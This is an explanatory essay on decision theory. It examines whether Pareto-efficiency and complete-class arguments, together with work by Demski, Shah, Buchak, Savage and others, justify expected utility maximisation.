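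Everyone agrees that the states should be independent of the act, but *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes several kinds of independence. An act and a state are logically independent if every combination of them is possible, probabilistically independent if the act is no evidence about the state, and causally independent if the act has no influence on it. The student's original states are only logically independent of studying. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice cannot influence the past prediction but is strong evidence about it. Whether the prediction is correct is probabilistically but not causally independent of the choice, because the probability is 90% whatever the agent does, but the choice determines whether the fixed prediction is correct. Evidential decision theory requires probabilistic independence and recommends taking one box, while causal decision theory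 requires causal independence and recommends taking both. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on the prediction, and only one if they could not rule out such an influence.

One sign of badly chosen states is that agents who follow the dominance argument regularly end up worse off than agents who ignore it. The student's table fails this test, because students who accept her reasoning will fail more exams. Causal decision theorists deny that the test works for Newcomb's problem, because the people who took both boxes and left with \$1,000 had an empty opaque box and so never had a chance at the million. The textbook chapter compares them to dark-haired people offered two buttons, "dark" and "blonde", where pressing the button that matches your hair pays a million to blondes and a thousand to everyone else. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde"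 gets rich, but that is no reason for a dark-haired person to press it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a causal decision theorist can still think it rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box in advance of the prediction. At that earlier time the prediction depends on what the agent does, so it is not yet a state even by the causal standard.

This dispute matters for an argument from Pareto efficiency because "never pass up a Pareto improvement" is not a definite rule until we specify which kind of independence the states must have. Demski prefers dominance arguments to money pumps because pointing out a Pareto improvement helps the agent. But an agent that plans to take one box, and is told that taking both is better in every state, can reply that people who follow this advice leave with about a ninth of the money.

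In the comments on *Complete Class*, Demski reports a more general objection from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, that Pareto arguments fail when the agent controls something they treated as a state. Garrabrant's example is a sentence that is true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below one half. Suppose the agent must report a probability $p$ for this sentence, and loses $(1-p)^2$ if it is true and $p^2$ if it is false. An agent that reports 0.5 makes the sentence false and loses 0.25. If the sentence were false whatever the agent reported, reporting 0 would be better. But reporting 0 makes the sentence true, and the agent then loses 1. The best report is 0.5. Demski was not sure that Garrabrant's claim makes sense, and thought the question was whether the theorem can apply at all when an agent reasons about sentences that refer to itself.

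### Outcomes fixed in advance

Suppose someone pays a penny to swap a pineapple pizza for an onion one, then swaps onion for mushroom and mushroom for pineapple. They seem to have wasted the penny, unless they enjoy swapping pizzas. If they do, "pineapple after three swaps" is a different outcome from "pineapple all along", and it may well be worth a penny more to them.

Rohin Shah takes this to its limit in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any policy whatever. For each history $h$ of what has happened so far and each action $a$, define

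$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The policy earns 1 at every step, and any policy that ever departs from it earns less. So every policy maximises some utility function, and no behaviour has to count as dominated. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Shah was arguing against the idea that a very intelligent AI system must pursue goals because people would notice no exploitable mistakes in its behaviour.

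The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still holds in such cases, but it rules out almost nothing. Most of its axioms are about lotteries, and an onlooker who sees only one definite history after another sees no lotteries. That leaves transitivity, which the onlooker can always satisfy by ranking each history the agent chose above the ones it didn't. Shah notes that the theorem can be more interesting if outcomes are snapshots of the world at a given time. But snapshots leave out things people care about, and Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system would have utilities over snapshots.

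A parent with one gift may prefer tossing a fair coin to choosing between Ann and Ben. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets the gift" and "Ben gets the gift", this preference violates independence. The violation disappears if we count "Ann gets the gift by a fair toss" as a separate outcome, because the parent can rank it above "Ann gets the gift because the parent chose her". This may describe the parent correctly, but if we add a new outcome every time an agent seems to break an axiom, no agent ever will. A list of outcomes is badly chosen if no possible behaviour would count as a mistake, so we have to settle it before looking at what the agent did.

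John Wentworth, a researcher who works on the theory of agents, replied that resources provide a yardstick. Money, for example, adds up across separate decisions, and more of it is better, other things equal. If someone pays \$3 in total to go round a circle of pizza toppings, then either they have no utility function over toppings or they do not prefer more money to less. They may still maximise some strange function of their trading history, but that is a different hypothesis from the one being tested. By this measure, an agent is inefficient if it could have reached the same results with fewer resources in every world-state. Wentworth expects this to imply substantive claims even about a bacterium swimming in search of food, some of which could turn out to be false.

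Shah agreed that coherence theorems have content if we specify the resources and assume that the agent has preferences about other things the resources can affect, but none about how it uses the resources themselves. These are extra assumptions, and an agent need not value the resource. The twitching robot has no use for money, and a person who hands money over for nothing may care about whoever receives it. Wentworth argues that money and energy help with so many different aims that we can expect any effective agent to want them. He describes this argument as intuitive rather than mathematical, and considers how to recognise a resource in an unfamiliar system an open problem. Measuring efficiency in resources therefore makes Pareto efficiency a real constraint only on agents that want those resources.

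### Utilities inside each state

The proof also needs numerical utilities, not just a ranking of outcomes. In Demski's example the three actions yield $(2,2)$, $(1,10)$ and $(10,1)$, and a fair coin toss between the last two averages $(5.5,5.5)$, which dominates the first, cautious action. If the cautious action yielded $(9,9)$ instead, it would still rank in the middle in both states, but it would beat the toss in both. An observer who knew only the rankings could not tell whether the cautious action was a mistake.

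Demski assigns utilities by applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem inside each world-state. Within state 1, the cautious outcome has utility 2 if the agent is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 1/9 chance of the best outcome and an 8/9 chance of the worst. It has utility 9 if the probabilities are reversed. Continuity guarantees that the agent is indifferent at some probability, and independence ensures that the same utility is correct in every other lottery.

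But independence and continuity are among the axioms that the argument was supposed to derive, so it is circular to obtain utilities this way and then infer independence from admissibility. The axioms inside a state cover only lotteries whose prizes the agent receives in that state, so the theorem still adds the weights that extend the comparison across states.

Independence inside states also matters, because the result can fail without it. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by their worst prize. It prefers 10 to 2 but is indifferent between them once each is mixed, half and half, with 1, so it violates independence. Let its menu be $(1,10)$, $(10,1)$, $(2,2)$ and all mixtures of these. The agent values a coin toss between the first two at only 1 in each state. No option on the menu dominates $(2,2)$ by the agent's own standards, but no weights make $(2,2)$ the best of the three actions. The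 proof fails for this agent at the first step, which values a mixture at the average utility of its parts.

Demski hopes to avoid this circularity by counting coin flips as part of the world-state, so that independence follows from admissibility. A theorem by Marcus Pivato would then give the utilities without assuming continuity, if we accept that some utilities may be infinite. The theorem applies to separable preferences, meaning that what the agent prefers in some world-states does not depend on what would have happened in the others. The plan therefore works only if separability also follows from admissibility.

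### Weights that need not be beliefs

Suppose we get utilities for every state by applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to each state separately. The theorem does not fix the unit of utility, so we can choose the unit in each state independently of the units in the others.

In the three-action example, the weights that balance $(1,10)$ and $(10,1)$ are a half each. Now double all the utilities in state 1. The payoffs become $(4,2)$, $(2,10)$ and $(20,1)$, and the weight $w$ on state 1 that balances the last two must satisfy

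$$2w+10(1-w)=20w+(1-w),$$

so $w=1/3$. The balancing weights have moved from $(1/2,1/2)$ to $(1/3,2/3)$. The agent's behaviour hasn't changed at all, because doubling a scale does not affect any of its choices. In general, for any positive numbers $k_i$,

$$\sum_i w_i\,u_i=\sum_i \frac{w_i}{k_i}\,(k_i u_i),$$

so choices reveal only the product of weight and utility. Dividing the utilities in state 1 by 99 would raise its weight from 50% to 99%.

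The problem of state-dependent utility is that choices alone don't show whether someone thinks a state is more likely or cares more about what happens in it. Suppose an onlooker counts each apple as one unit of utility and infers from a farmer's choices that the weights are one third on a normal field and two thirds on a strange one. The farmer may think a strange field is twice as likely, or may think the two are equally likely but expect a strange field to come with a famine in which each apple matters twice as much. Either way, the farmer plants the same crops. We can predict what the farmer plants without knowing which explanation is right, but we need to know before we can call the weights beliefs.

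One response is to stipulate that each outcome has the same utility in every state. Savage's theorem represents preferences this way, although its axioms exclude only some forms of state-dependent utility. The stipulation makes the weights unique, but only once we have decided what counts as the same outcome. Suppose apples cost \$1 each if the field is normal and \$2 each if it is strange, and a farmer's choices fit equal weights when we count payoffs in apples. If we count in dollars instead, the weights become 2/3 on normal and 1/3 on strange, because a dollar buys half as many apples in the strange case. We cannot determine from the farmer's choices whether apples or dollars are the right unit.

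Hill (2010), in *An additively separable representation in the Savage framework*, gives a single value to each combination of state and outcome instead of separating beliefs from utilities. An option's value is the sum of the values of the combinations it produces. The result does not need two of Savage's axioms, monotonicity and weak comparative probability, and Hill considers it as useful as Savage's for many economic purposes.

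Choices can reveal some beliefs regardless of the units. If the farmer thinks clover grows on 80% of normal fields and 30% of strange ones, seeing clover multiplies the ratio of the two weights by 8/3 on any scale, so the farmer's choices can show how strongly they treat clover as evidence of a normal field. If the onlooker also knows that the farmer expects clover on 55% of fields overall, the onlooker can find the farmer's probability $p$ of a normal field by solving $0.8p+0.3(1-p)=0.55$, which gives $p=1/2$. But the onlooker must first learn the 55%, which is itself one of the farmer's beliefs.

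### Chances

Those percentages for clover are another input. They are the likelihoods, $p(x\mid\theta)$, in the theorem. Demski objects that an argument for using probabilities should not assume that the agent already has some, and proposes to refine the states until each one fixes what the agent will observe. "Normal field" splits into "normal with clover" and "normal without clover", and every likelihood becomes zero or one. The four policies then have these payoffs in apples:

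| Policy | Normal, clover | Normal, none | Strange, clover | Strange, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plant apples | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always plant carrots | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Apples if clover, carrots if none | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Carrots if clover, apples if none | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The theorem still applies to this table, which is a special case, but admissibility now rules out less. With two states, following the clover dominated doing the reverse, by $(8,3.5)$ to $(2,1.5)$. With four states, doing the reverse is admissible, because it does better on normal fields without clover and on strange fields with it. It is the best policy under weights of, say, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 for the four columns, which would suit an agent that thought clover was a sign of a strange field. The 80% and 30%, which were fixed inputs before the refinement, are now part of the weights, and Pareto efficiency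 allows any positive weights.

Mixing is harder to do without, and Demski calls it much more central to the argument. The agent needs a chance device whose probabilities are known and are the same in every world-state. Suppose the coin that decides between $(10,1)$ and $(1,10)$ picks $(10,1)$ with probability 5% in state 1 and 95% in state 2. The toss then yields an expected $0.05\times10+0.95\times1=1.45$ in both states, which is worse than the cautious $(2,2)$. An agent that doesn't know whether a coin is related to the state has no reason to think that tossing it is an improvement. So even after we remove the likelihoods, the proof still assumes agreed probabilities for the coin.

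### Probabilities from imaginary bets

Demski's earlier essay *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* gets probabilities from imaginary bets, without assuming that the agent already believes in things like fair coins.

The agent starts with nothing but choices between propositions, such as "I plant apples" and "I plant carrots". From any set of them it must choose at least one, which builds in completeness. Demski then adds imaginary money, and contracts that pay a fixed sum if a given proposition is true. The rules for money are strict:

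- More money is better, and adding the same sum to every option never changes the choice.
- The agent will pay some small amount for anything it strictly prefers, and enough money outweighs any preference.
- The value of a contract does not depend on which other contracts the agent holds or how much money it has.

Demski proves that any preferences between propositions can be extended to money in this way, as long as infinitely large and infinitely small sums are allowed. The rules therefore do not restrict what the agent originally prefers.

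A bookie offers the agent a series of trades and then tests which propositions are true. Roughly, the agent regrets the game if it ends up no better off than it would have been by keeping what it started with. The bookie has a *generalised Dutch book* if the agent regrets the game however it goes and ends up strictly worse off in at least one case.

The probability of a proposition is the value to the agent of a contract that pays \$1 if it is true. Suppose an agent values a \$1 contract on "normal" at \$0.40 and one on "strange" at \$0.40, although the field must be one or the other. The bookie starts it off with both contracts, which together are sure to pay \$1, and buys them back for \$0.41 each. The agent ends up with \$0.82 whichever field it is. To be safe from such books, its probabilities must add up correctly, and every proposition that could be true must have a probability above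 zero. Its preferences must also be transitive, and for any two propositions $A$ and $B$ that cannot both be true,

$$P(A\text{ or }B)\,U(A\text{ or }B)=P(A)\,U(A)+P(B)\,U(B).$$

Conversely, an agent with probabilities and utilities of this form can extend its preferences to money so that no generalised Dutch book can exploit it.

The formula comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory. An act's value depends on what is likely to be true if the agent performs it, so the formula doesn't require a list of states that are independent of the act. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has the higher value under this formula, which a causal decision theorist would count against it.

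The construction also separates probabilities from utilities, but only because its rules for money make a dollar worth the same whatever else is true. If a farmer thought the two kinds of field equally likely but valued a dollar twice as much in a strange one, a \$1 contract on "strange" would be worth two thirds of a guaranteed dollar, and we would misread the price as a probability of 2/3. Demski replies that assumptions about imaginary money cannot be wrong. The important question is whether an argument from such hypothetical bets should persuade anyone.

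Demski had doubts about that even then, and wondered whether slightly different definitions would have led to a different decision theory. Under the rules, the agent considers only what is on offer in the current round, so it cannot notice a money pump and stop trading. In a comment on the essay, Demski describes a theory by the economist John Quiggin in which the bookie must keep every earlier offer open. This change blocks the money-pump argument for transitivity, and the agent may then use different utility functions for different sets of options.

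## Deriving independence by counting coin flips as part of the world-state

Demski hopes to derive independence from admissibility. Independence requires an agent that prefers $X$ to $Y$ to keep that preference when each is mixed with the same $Z$. An agent follows a mixed policy by observing a coin flip and acting on the result, which is a fact about the world. *Complete Class* therefore splits each world-state into smaller ones according to how the coin lands. Demski argues that, after this split, any agent that violates independence is passing up a Pareto improvement.

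The essay covers this step in a few sentences, and a commenter asked Demski to elaborate. The full argument works when $X$ and $Y$ are certain outcomes, but when they are lotteries it needs another premise that is nearly the same as independence.

### The argument in steps

The option $X/Z$ gives $X$ if a coin lands heads and $Z$ if it lands tails. The coin can be biased, as long as its chances are known.

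1. The agent prefers $X$ to $Y$.
2. It violates independence by picking $Y/Z$ when $X/Z$ is available.
3. If the coin lands tails, both options give $Z$.
4. If the coin lands heads, $X/Z$ gives $X$ and $Y/Z$ gives $Y$, and the agent prefers $X$.
5. So $X/Z$ is better under heads and equally good under tails, which means that the agent picked a dominated option.

The argument also applies to an agent that is indifferent between $X/Z$ and $Y/Z$, since it might pick either. To be sure of never picking the dominated option, $Y/Z$, it has to strictly prefer $X/Z$.

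This matters because expected utility theory needs the strict preference. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, shows this with a deliberately implausible theory in which every outcome is good, neutral or cancelling. A lottery's value is the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. An agent that follows this theory satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity, and if it prefers $X$ to $Y$ it never prefers $Y/Z$ to $X/Z$. If $X$ is good, $Y$ neutral and $Z$ cancelling, the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$. But with a fair coin, $X/Z$ and $Y/Z$ are both worth zero, so the agent is indifferent between them and does not maximise expected utility. Demski's argument rules this agent out, because $Y/Z$ is worse than $X/Z$ under heads and no better under tails.

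### When X and Y are certain outcomes

Gustafsson introduces independence with a similar case. A coin toss decides whether you go on a trip to Freedonia (heads) or to Sylvania (tails). Someone offers to add travel money if the coin lands heads. You should want the offer, since you end up with more money under heads and the same trip to Sylvania under tails.

Here the argument uses only dominance over outcomes, which compares final outcomes one fully specified world-state at a time. Hardly anyone objects to this, including people who reject independence. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, call the principle virtually universal, and point out that most of the current rivals to expected utility satisfy it. (Some of them satisfy only part of it. An agent that judges options by their worst case never prefers a dominated option, but it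 can be indifferent to an improvement that leaves the worst case unchanged.)

So Demski's sketch shows that if $X$ and $Y$ are certain outcomes and the agent never picks a dominated option, then its preferences must satisfy this case of independence. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes the axiom for all lotteries.

### A risk-averse agent that passes the test

The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, on which a rational agent may care about how a gamble's possible results are spread out, as well as about their average. List the possible utilities from worst to best, $u_1\le u_2\le\dots\le u_n$, and let $P_k$ be the probability of getting at least $u_k$. The value of the gamble is

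$$u_1+\sum_{k=2}^{n} r(P_k)\,(u_k-u_{k-1}).$$

The agent is certain to get at least $u_1$, so $u_1$ counts in full. Each further increase in utility is weighted by $r(P)$, where $P$ is the probability of getting at least that much and $r$ represents the agent's attitude to risk. If $r(P)=P$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r(P)=P^2$, the agent discounts improvements it is not sure to get, so it values a 50% chance of one extra unit at 0.25 rather than 0.5.

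Take an agent that squares probabilities in this way, and three options measured in units of utility:

- $X$ is 1 for certain.
- $Y$ is a gamble that pays 1.5 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. Its value is $0.8^2\times1.5=0.96$.
- $Z$ is 1.5 for certain.

The agent prefers $X$ to $Y$. Suppose a fair coin toss mixes each with $Z$. $X/Z$ guarantees 1 and has a 50% chance of another 0.5, so it is worth $1+0.5^2\times0.5=1.125$. $Y/Z$ pays 1.5 with probability 0.9, so it is worth $0.9^2\times1.5=1.215$. The agent therefore prefers $Y/Z$ to $X/Z$, which violates independence.

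$X$ falls short of a guaranteed payoff of 1.5 by 0.5, and $Y$ falls short by 0.54. Mixing with $Z$ nearly halves $Y$'s shortfall, to 0.285, but reduces $X$'s only to 0.375. This is because the agent gives most weight to the lowest payoffs, and the lowest payoff in $X/Z$, which is 1, comes up half the time.

According to Demski's sketch, this agent must be passing up a Pareto improvement. To check, list the states:

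| State | Probability | $X/Z$ | $Y/Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, gamble wins | 0.4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Heads, gamble loses | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the coin lands heads, $Y/Z$ does better when the gamble wins and $X/Z$ does better when it loses. Neither dominates the other, so the agent has violated independence without picking a dominated option.

Under a stronger test, one lottery *stochastically dominates* another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of utility, and a higher chance for some level, regardless of which state produces which payoff. Neither $X/Z$ nor $Y/Z$ dominates the other by this test either, because $X/Z$ has the higher chance of paying at least 1 (100% against 90%) and $Y/Z$ has the higher chance of paying 1.5 (90% against 50%). As Gustafsson notes, Buchak accepts stochastic dominance while defending preferences that violate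 independence.

### The missing premise is separability

The mistake is in step 4. The agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ when those are its only prospects. It doesn't follow that $X$ is the better thing to have under heads when $Z$ is what would have come under tails. We can see the difference by changing what the agent gets under tails and recalculating:

| Payoff under tails | Value with $X$ under heads | Value with $Y$ under heads |
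|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.215 |

The agent prefers $X$ under heads if tails pays less than 1.275, and $Y$ if tails pays more. Which one is better under heads therefore depends on what happens under tails.

Step 4 therefore relies on dominance over events, which compares two options by the lotteries they give within each broad event, such as heads or tails. This makes sense only if preferences are separable, meaning that preferences about what happens under heads don't depend on what would have happened under tails.

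This premise completes the argument if we also assume that the coin is independent of the chances inside $X$ and $Y$. The commenter who asked for more detail suspected that the argument needed independent probabilities, and it needs them here. Suppose that $Y$ were at least as good as $X$ under heads. Since the coin is irrelevant to both gambles, $Y$ would be at least as good under tails too. By dominance over events, $Y$ would then be at least as good as $X$ overall, which contradicts the agent's preference for $X$. So $X$ is better under heads, and dominance over events makes $X/Z$ better than $Y/Z$.

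Savage built his theory around an idea of this kind, the *sure-thing principle*. His example is a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Republican would, so he concludes that he should buy now, without knowing who will win. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision-making is accepted so readily.

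The example leaves open how much the businessman learns along with the winner's name. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, distinguish two readings. If the winner settles everything he cares about, he is comparing outcomes. If much remains uncertain after the election, he is comparing lotteries within events. Savage used the principle informally, to motivate two separate axioms:

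- Separability, Savage's postulate P2: if two options agree outside some event, the preference between them does not depend on what they agree on.
- State-independence, his postulate P3: the agent ranks outcomes in the same order whichever event produces them, leaving aside events it treats as impossible.

Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, for complete and transitive preferences, separability is equivalent to dominance over events, and state-independence is equivalent to dominance over outcomes. Neither separability nor state-independence implies the other. An agent that maximises expected utility but whose tastes change with the weather can satisfy separability without state-independence, while Buchak's agent satisfies state-independence without separability.

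Separability and transitivity together imply dominance over events. Suppose option $f$ is at least as good as option $g$ within every event. We can turn $f$ into $g$ by changing what happens in one event at a time. By separability, whether a change is an improvement doesn't depend on what happens in the other events, so none of the changes is an improvement. By transitivity, $f$ is at least as good as $g$.

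For the converse, suppose dominance over events holds and $X/Z$ is at least as good as $Y/Z$. If we replace $Z$ with anything else, $Z'$, then $X$ is still at least as good as $Y$ within heads, by the original comparison, and $Z'$ is as good as itself within tails. So by dominance $X/Z'$ is at least as good as $Y/Z'$, and the preference doesn't depend on what happens under tails.

Dominance over events is separability in different words, although it sounds like a harmless extension of "never pass up a Pareto improvement". It therefore can't give someone who doubts separability a reason to accept it. Demski's next step has the same limitation, because it uses a theorem from Pivato (2011), *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, that assumes separability. Pivato identifies this assumption with Savage's postulate.

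Dominance over outcomes covers part of separability. If $x$ and $y$ are certain outcomes, a preference for $x$ over $y$ under heads can't depend on what happens under tails. Baccelli and Hartmann show that the remaining part is a rule for conflicts, where one option is better than another in part of an event and worse in the rest of it. The agent must settle such a conflict in the same way whatever would happen outside the event. Buchak's agent violates this rule. Under heads, $Y$ is better than $X$ if the gamble wins and worse if it loses, and the agent settles that conflict differently when tails pays 1 than when it pays 1.5. Dominance over outcomes doesn't rule this out because it applies only when there is no conflict.

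Savage's theorem seems to depend mostly on separability. In the version for options with finitely many possible outcomes, Baccelli and Hartmann find that dominance over outcomes can be replaced by a much weaker condition, which applies only when the worst outcome of one option is at least as good as the best outcome of the other.

### Finer states leave fewer improvements

Demski's method is to put more into the world-state. To see what this does to the number of Pareto improvements, describe the choice between $X/Z$ and $Y/Z$ using the coin alone, and enter the agent's own value for whatever it gets:

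| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| $X/Z$ | 1 | 1.5 |
| $Y/Z$ | 0.96 | 1.5 |

In this table, $Y/Z$ is dominated. Once we also split heads by whether the gamble wins, $Y/Z$ is no longer dominated, because it does better in one of the new states.

This holds more generally. Suppose one option dominates another in the finest description of the world. Then within any broad event, it is at least as good in every state that makes up the event. An agent that respects dominance over outcomes will therefore find it at least as good in every event as well. The reverse is false, as the two tables show. So splitting the states can remove Pareto improvements but can't create any. (Splitting the farmer's fields by whether clover grew on them had the same effect.)

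Demski could split world-states by the coin's result and leave the gamble's result out. But it's hard to see why only the coin's result should belong in the world-state, since both are chance devices with known odds. If we include both results, only dominance over outcomes is left, which doesn't imply independence.

The complete class theorem still applies to each choice. If the weight on the gamble winning, given heads, is above two thirds, $Y$ has the higher weighted sum, so such weights support picking $Y/Z$. Picking $X$ over $Y$ requires an overall weight on winning below two thirds. A single set of weights can fit both choices only if it makes the gamble more likely to win when the coin lands heads, although the coin and the gamble are unrelated.

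Dominance over outcomes can conflict with independence when an agent has incomplete preferences. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, considers the principle that an agent that prefers one lottery to another must also prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This principle always holds when preferences are complete. Lederman shows that it is incompatible with independence when preferences are incomplete and there are enough outcomes to choose from.

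Suppose an agent scores everything by two standards that it can't weigh against each other, and prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has a higher average score on both. These preferences satisfy independence. A fair coin toss between a prize that scores $(10,1)$ and one that scores $(1,10)$ averages $(5.5,5.5)$, so the agent prefers the toss to a prize that scores $(2,2)$. But it doesn't prefer either prize in the toss to the $(2,2)$ prize, because each scores only 1 on one of the standards.

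### Two ways of dividing the states

A more promising use of dominance over events is to assume separability only for two ways of dividing the states that cut across each other, such as the results of two unrelated coins, rather than for every event.

One division isn't enough to produce expected utility. Consider an agent that squares probabilities but works in stages, first valuing what it would get on each side of a penny and then combining the two values by the same formula. This agent satisfies dominance over events for the penny. With the penny as the coin, it values $X/Z$ at 1.125, as before, but it now values $Y/Z$ at $0.96+0.25\times0.54=1.095$. It prefers $X/Z$, as Demski's argument requires, but doesn't maximise expected utility. It can do both because it treats a two-stage gamble differently from a one-stage lottery with the same overall chances.

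Now add a dime, and suppose that if the dime lands heads, the agent can have either 0.4 for certain or a bet that pays 1 if the penny also lands heads. Which it prefers depends on what happens if the dime lands tails:

| If the dime lands tails | Value with the certain 0.4 | Value with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.0625 |
| 1 if the penny lands tails, otherwise nothing | 0.2125 | 0.25 |

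In the bottom row, the bet makes the outcomes more equal between the two sides of the penny, so the agent likes the bet more than it otherwise would. The agent's preferences are separable for the penny but not for the dime.

Li, Rohde and Wakker (2023), in *Million-Dollar Question*, argue that many disputes in economics come down to this choice of which division to work through first. They picture the possibilities as a table that can be added up by rows or by columns. Alternatives to expected utility usually give up separability and keep dominance, which they call monotonicity. That works with a single kind of component, such as a list of states, but Li and colleagues show that with two kinds, one cannot keep dominance for both rows and columns while giving up separability.

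A theorem that the economist W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 explains why. A set of states is separable if the agent's preferences about what happens in those states don't depend on what happens in the others. Gorman showed that if two separable sets overlap, and every state matters to the agent, then their overlap and their union are also separable.

Label the four results of the two coins $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$:

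| | Dime heads | Dime tails |
|---|---|---|
| Penny heads | $a$ | $b$ |
| Penny tails | $c$ | $d$ |

Suppose preferences are separable for each row and for each column.

1. A row and a column overlap in a single cell. So every single cell is separable.
2. A row and a column together cover three cells. So every set of three cells is separable.
3. The sets $\{a,b,d\}$ and $\{a,c,d\}$ overlap in $\{a,d\}$. So this diagonal is separable, and the other diagonal is too, by the same reasoning.

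Every set of cells is now separable, although we started with only the rows and the columns. An earlier theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu then says that the value of an option is a sum with one term per cell:

$$U=u_a(x_a)+u_b(x_b)+u_c(x_c)+u_d(x_d).$$

Mongin and Pivato prove this for tables of any finite size with at least two rows and two columns. The terms may still differ from cell to cell. To get expected utility, they add that the agent ranks the possible contents of a row in the same way for every row, and likewise for columns. This expresses the idea that learning how one coin landed tells the agent nothing about the other. The formula then becomes

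$$W=\sum_i\sum_j q_i\,p_j\,u(x_{ij}),$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the payoff in row $i$ and column $j$. There is one utility function for all the cells, and the positive numbers $q_i$ and $p_j$ each add to one. They can be read as the agent's probabilities for the two coins, and multiplying them is the standard rule for unrelated events.

This theorem comes close to what Demski wanted. It doesn't assume that the coins have known probabilities or that the agent has any attitude to lotteries. Mongin and Pivato offer it as an answer to the complaint that other derivations of subjective probability start from lotteries whose probabilities are already given.

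The theorem does have other premises:

- Preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity here means roughly that a small enough change in the payoffs can't reverse a strict preference. Demski hoped to do without it.
- A higher payoff in any cell is better, other things equal.
- There are enough possible options. It is sufficient if the payoff in each cell can take any value in some interval, whatever the other cells contain.

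The last premise matters because, with only a few possible payoffs, an agent's preferences can be separable for every set of states even though no sum of this kind fits them. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found an example in 1959 with five states and two payoffs.

The theorem's main assumption is dominance over events, which it applies twice, once to the rows and once to the columns. Mongin and Pivato acknowledge that this is demanding, and remark that such results can be read as either characterisations or impossibility theorems. Someone who finds expected utility too restrictive can conclude that dominance over events must fail for at least one of the coins.

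### Whether it should matter what would have happened

The derivation therefore depends on whether a rational agent's preferences must be separable. Separability clearly fails for baskets of goods because, as Mongin and Pivato point out, it would rule out complements and substitutes. Separability over time is also doubtful, because what we consume today can change what we enjoy tomorrow.

World-states seem different from goods like milk and tea, because at most one state is actual. Milk can improve tea because we drink them together. But if the coin lands heads, we never get what tails would have given us, so it can't improve or spoil what we do get. The economist Paul Samuelson at first rejected independence but changed his mind in 1950, largely for this reason.

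The best-known challenge is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. Gustafsson sets them out like this, with prizes in millions of dollars:

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Gamble 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. The two pairs differ only in the 89% column, where both gambles in each pair pay the same, so no expected utility maximiser can have both preferences. Buchak's agent can. If the prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and the agent squares probabilities, it values Gambles 1 to 4 at 1, 0.9901, 0.0121 and 0.02.

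Savage had these preferences too when he first saw the problem. He then put the gambles in a table like this one, decided that the 89% column shouldn't affect his choice, and concluded that one of his preferences had been a mistake. Many people who see the table find this persuasive. But Savage's reasoning relies on separability, so it won't convince someone who thinks the 89% column matters because it determines whether a million dollars is guaranteed.

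One suggested explanation for these preferences is regret. If you take Gamble 2 and get nothing, you know you gave up a certain million, and that may feel worse than getting nothing from Gamble 4. In that case, the two zeros in the table are different outcomes, and once we include the regret in the table, the preferences no longer violate separability.

Fairness is similar. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism with a case much like that of a parent who has one gift for Ann or Ben and prefers to toss a coin. Suppose the parent thinks it equally good for either child to have the gift, and the coin would give it to Ann on heads and Ben on tails. Compared with giving Ann the gift outright, tossing has the same result if the coin lands heads and an equally good result if it lands tails. So by dominance over outcomes, tossing is no better. If the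 parent would pay a penny to toss, they would be choosing a dominated option, since giving Ann the gift and keeping the penny is better in both states.

This conflict is more serious than the one with Buchak's agent, who never violates dominance over outcomes. The philosopher John Broome responds by counting unfairness as part of the outcome. This removes the conflict, but the same kind of redescription would excuse any behaviour if it had no limits.

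Unknown odds provide another reason to look across states. Gustafsson describes a version of Ellsberg's experiment with a single urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win \$100 on red than on black, but would rather win it on black or yellow than on red or yellow. The two pairs of bets differ only in whether yellow pays. If yellow pays nothing, red has a known chance of one third, while black could have any chance from zero to two thirds. If yellow pays, "black or yellow" has a known chance of two thirds, and "red or yellow" is the bet with unknown odds. Whether yellow pays therefore changes which bet has known odds, even though the ball can't be both black and yellow.

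Buchak defends the Allais preferences without redescribing the outcomes. On her account, getting nothing is equally bad whichever gamble led to it. But the agent has to choose a whole gamble before knowing the state, and a whole gamble has features that no single state has, such as its worst possible result and how likely that result is. Buchak thinks a rational agent may decide for itself how much these features count.

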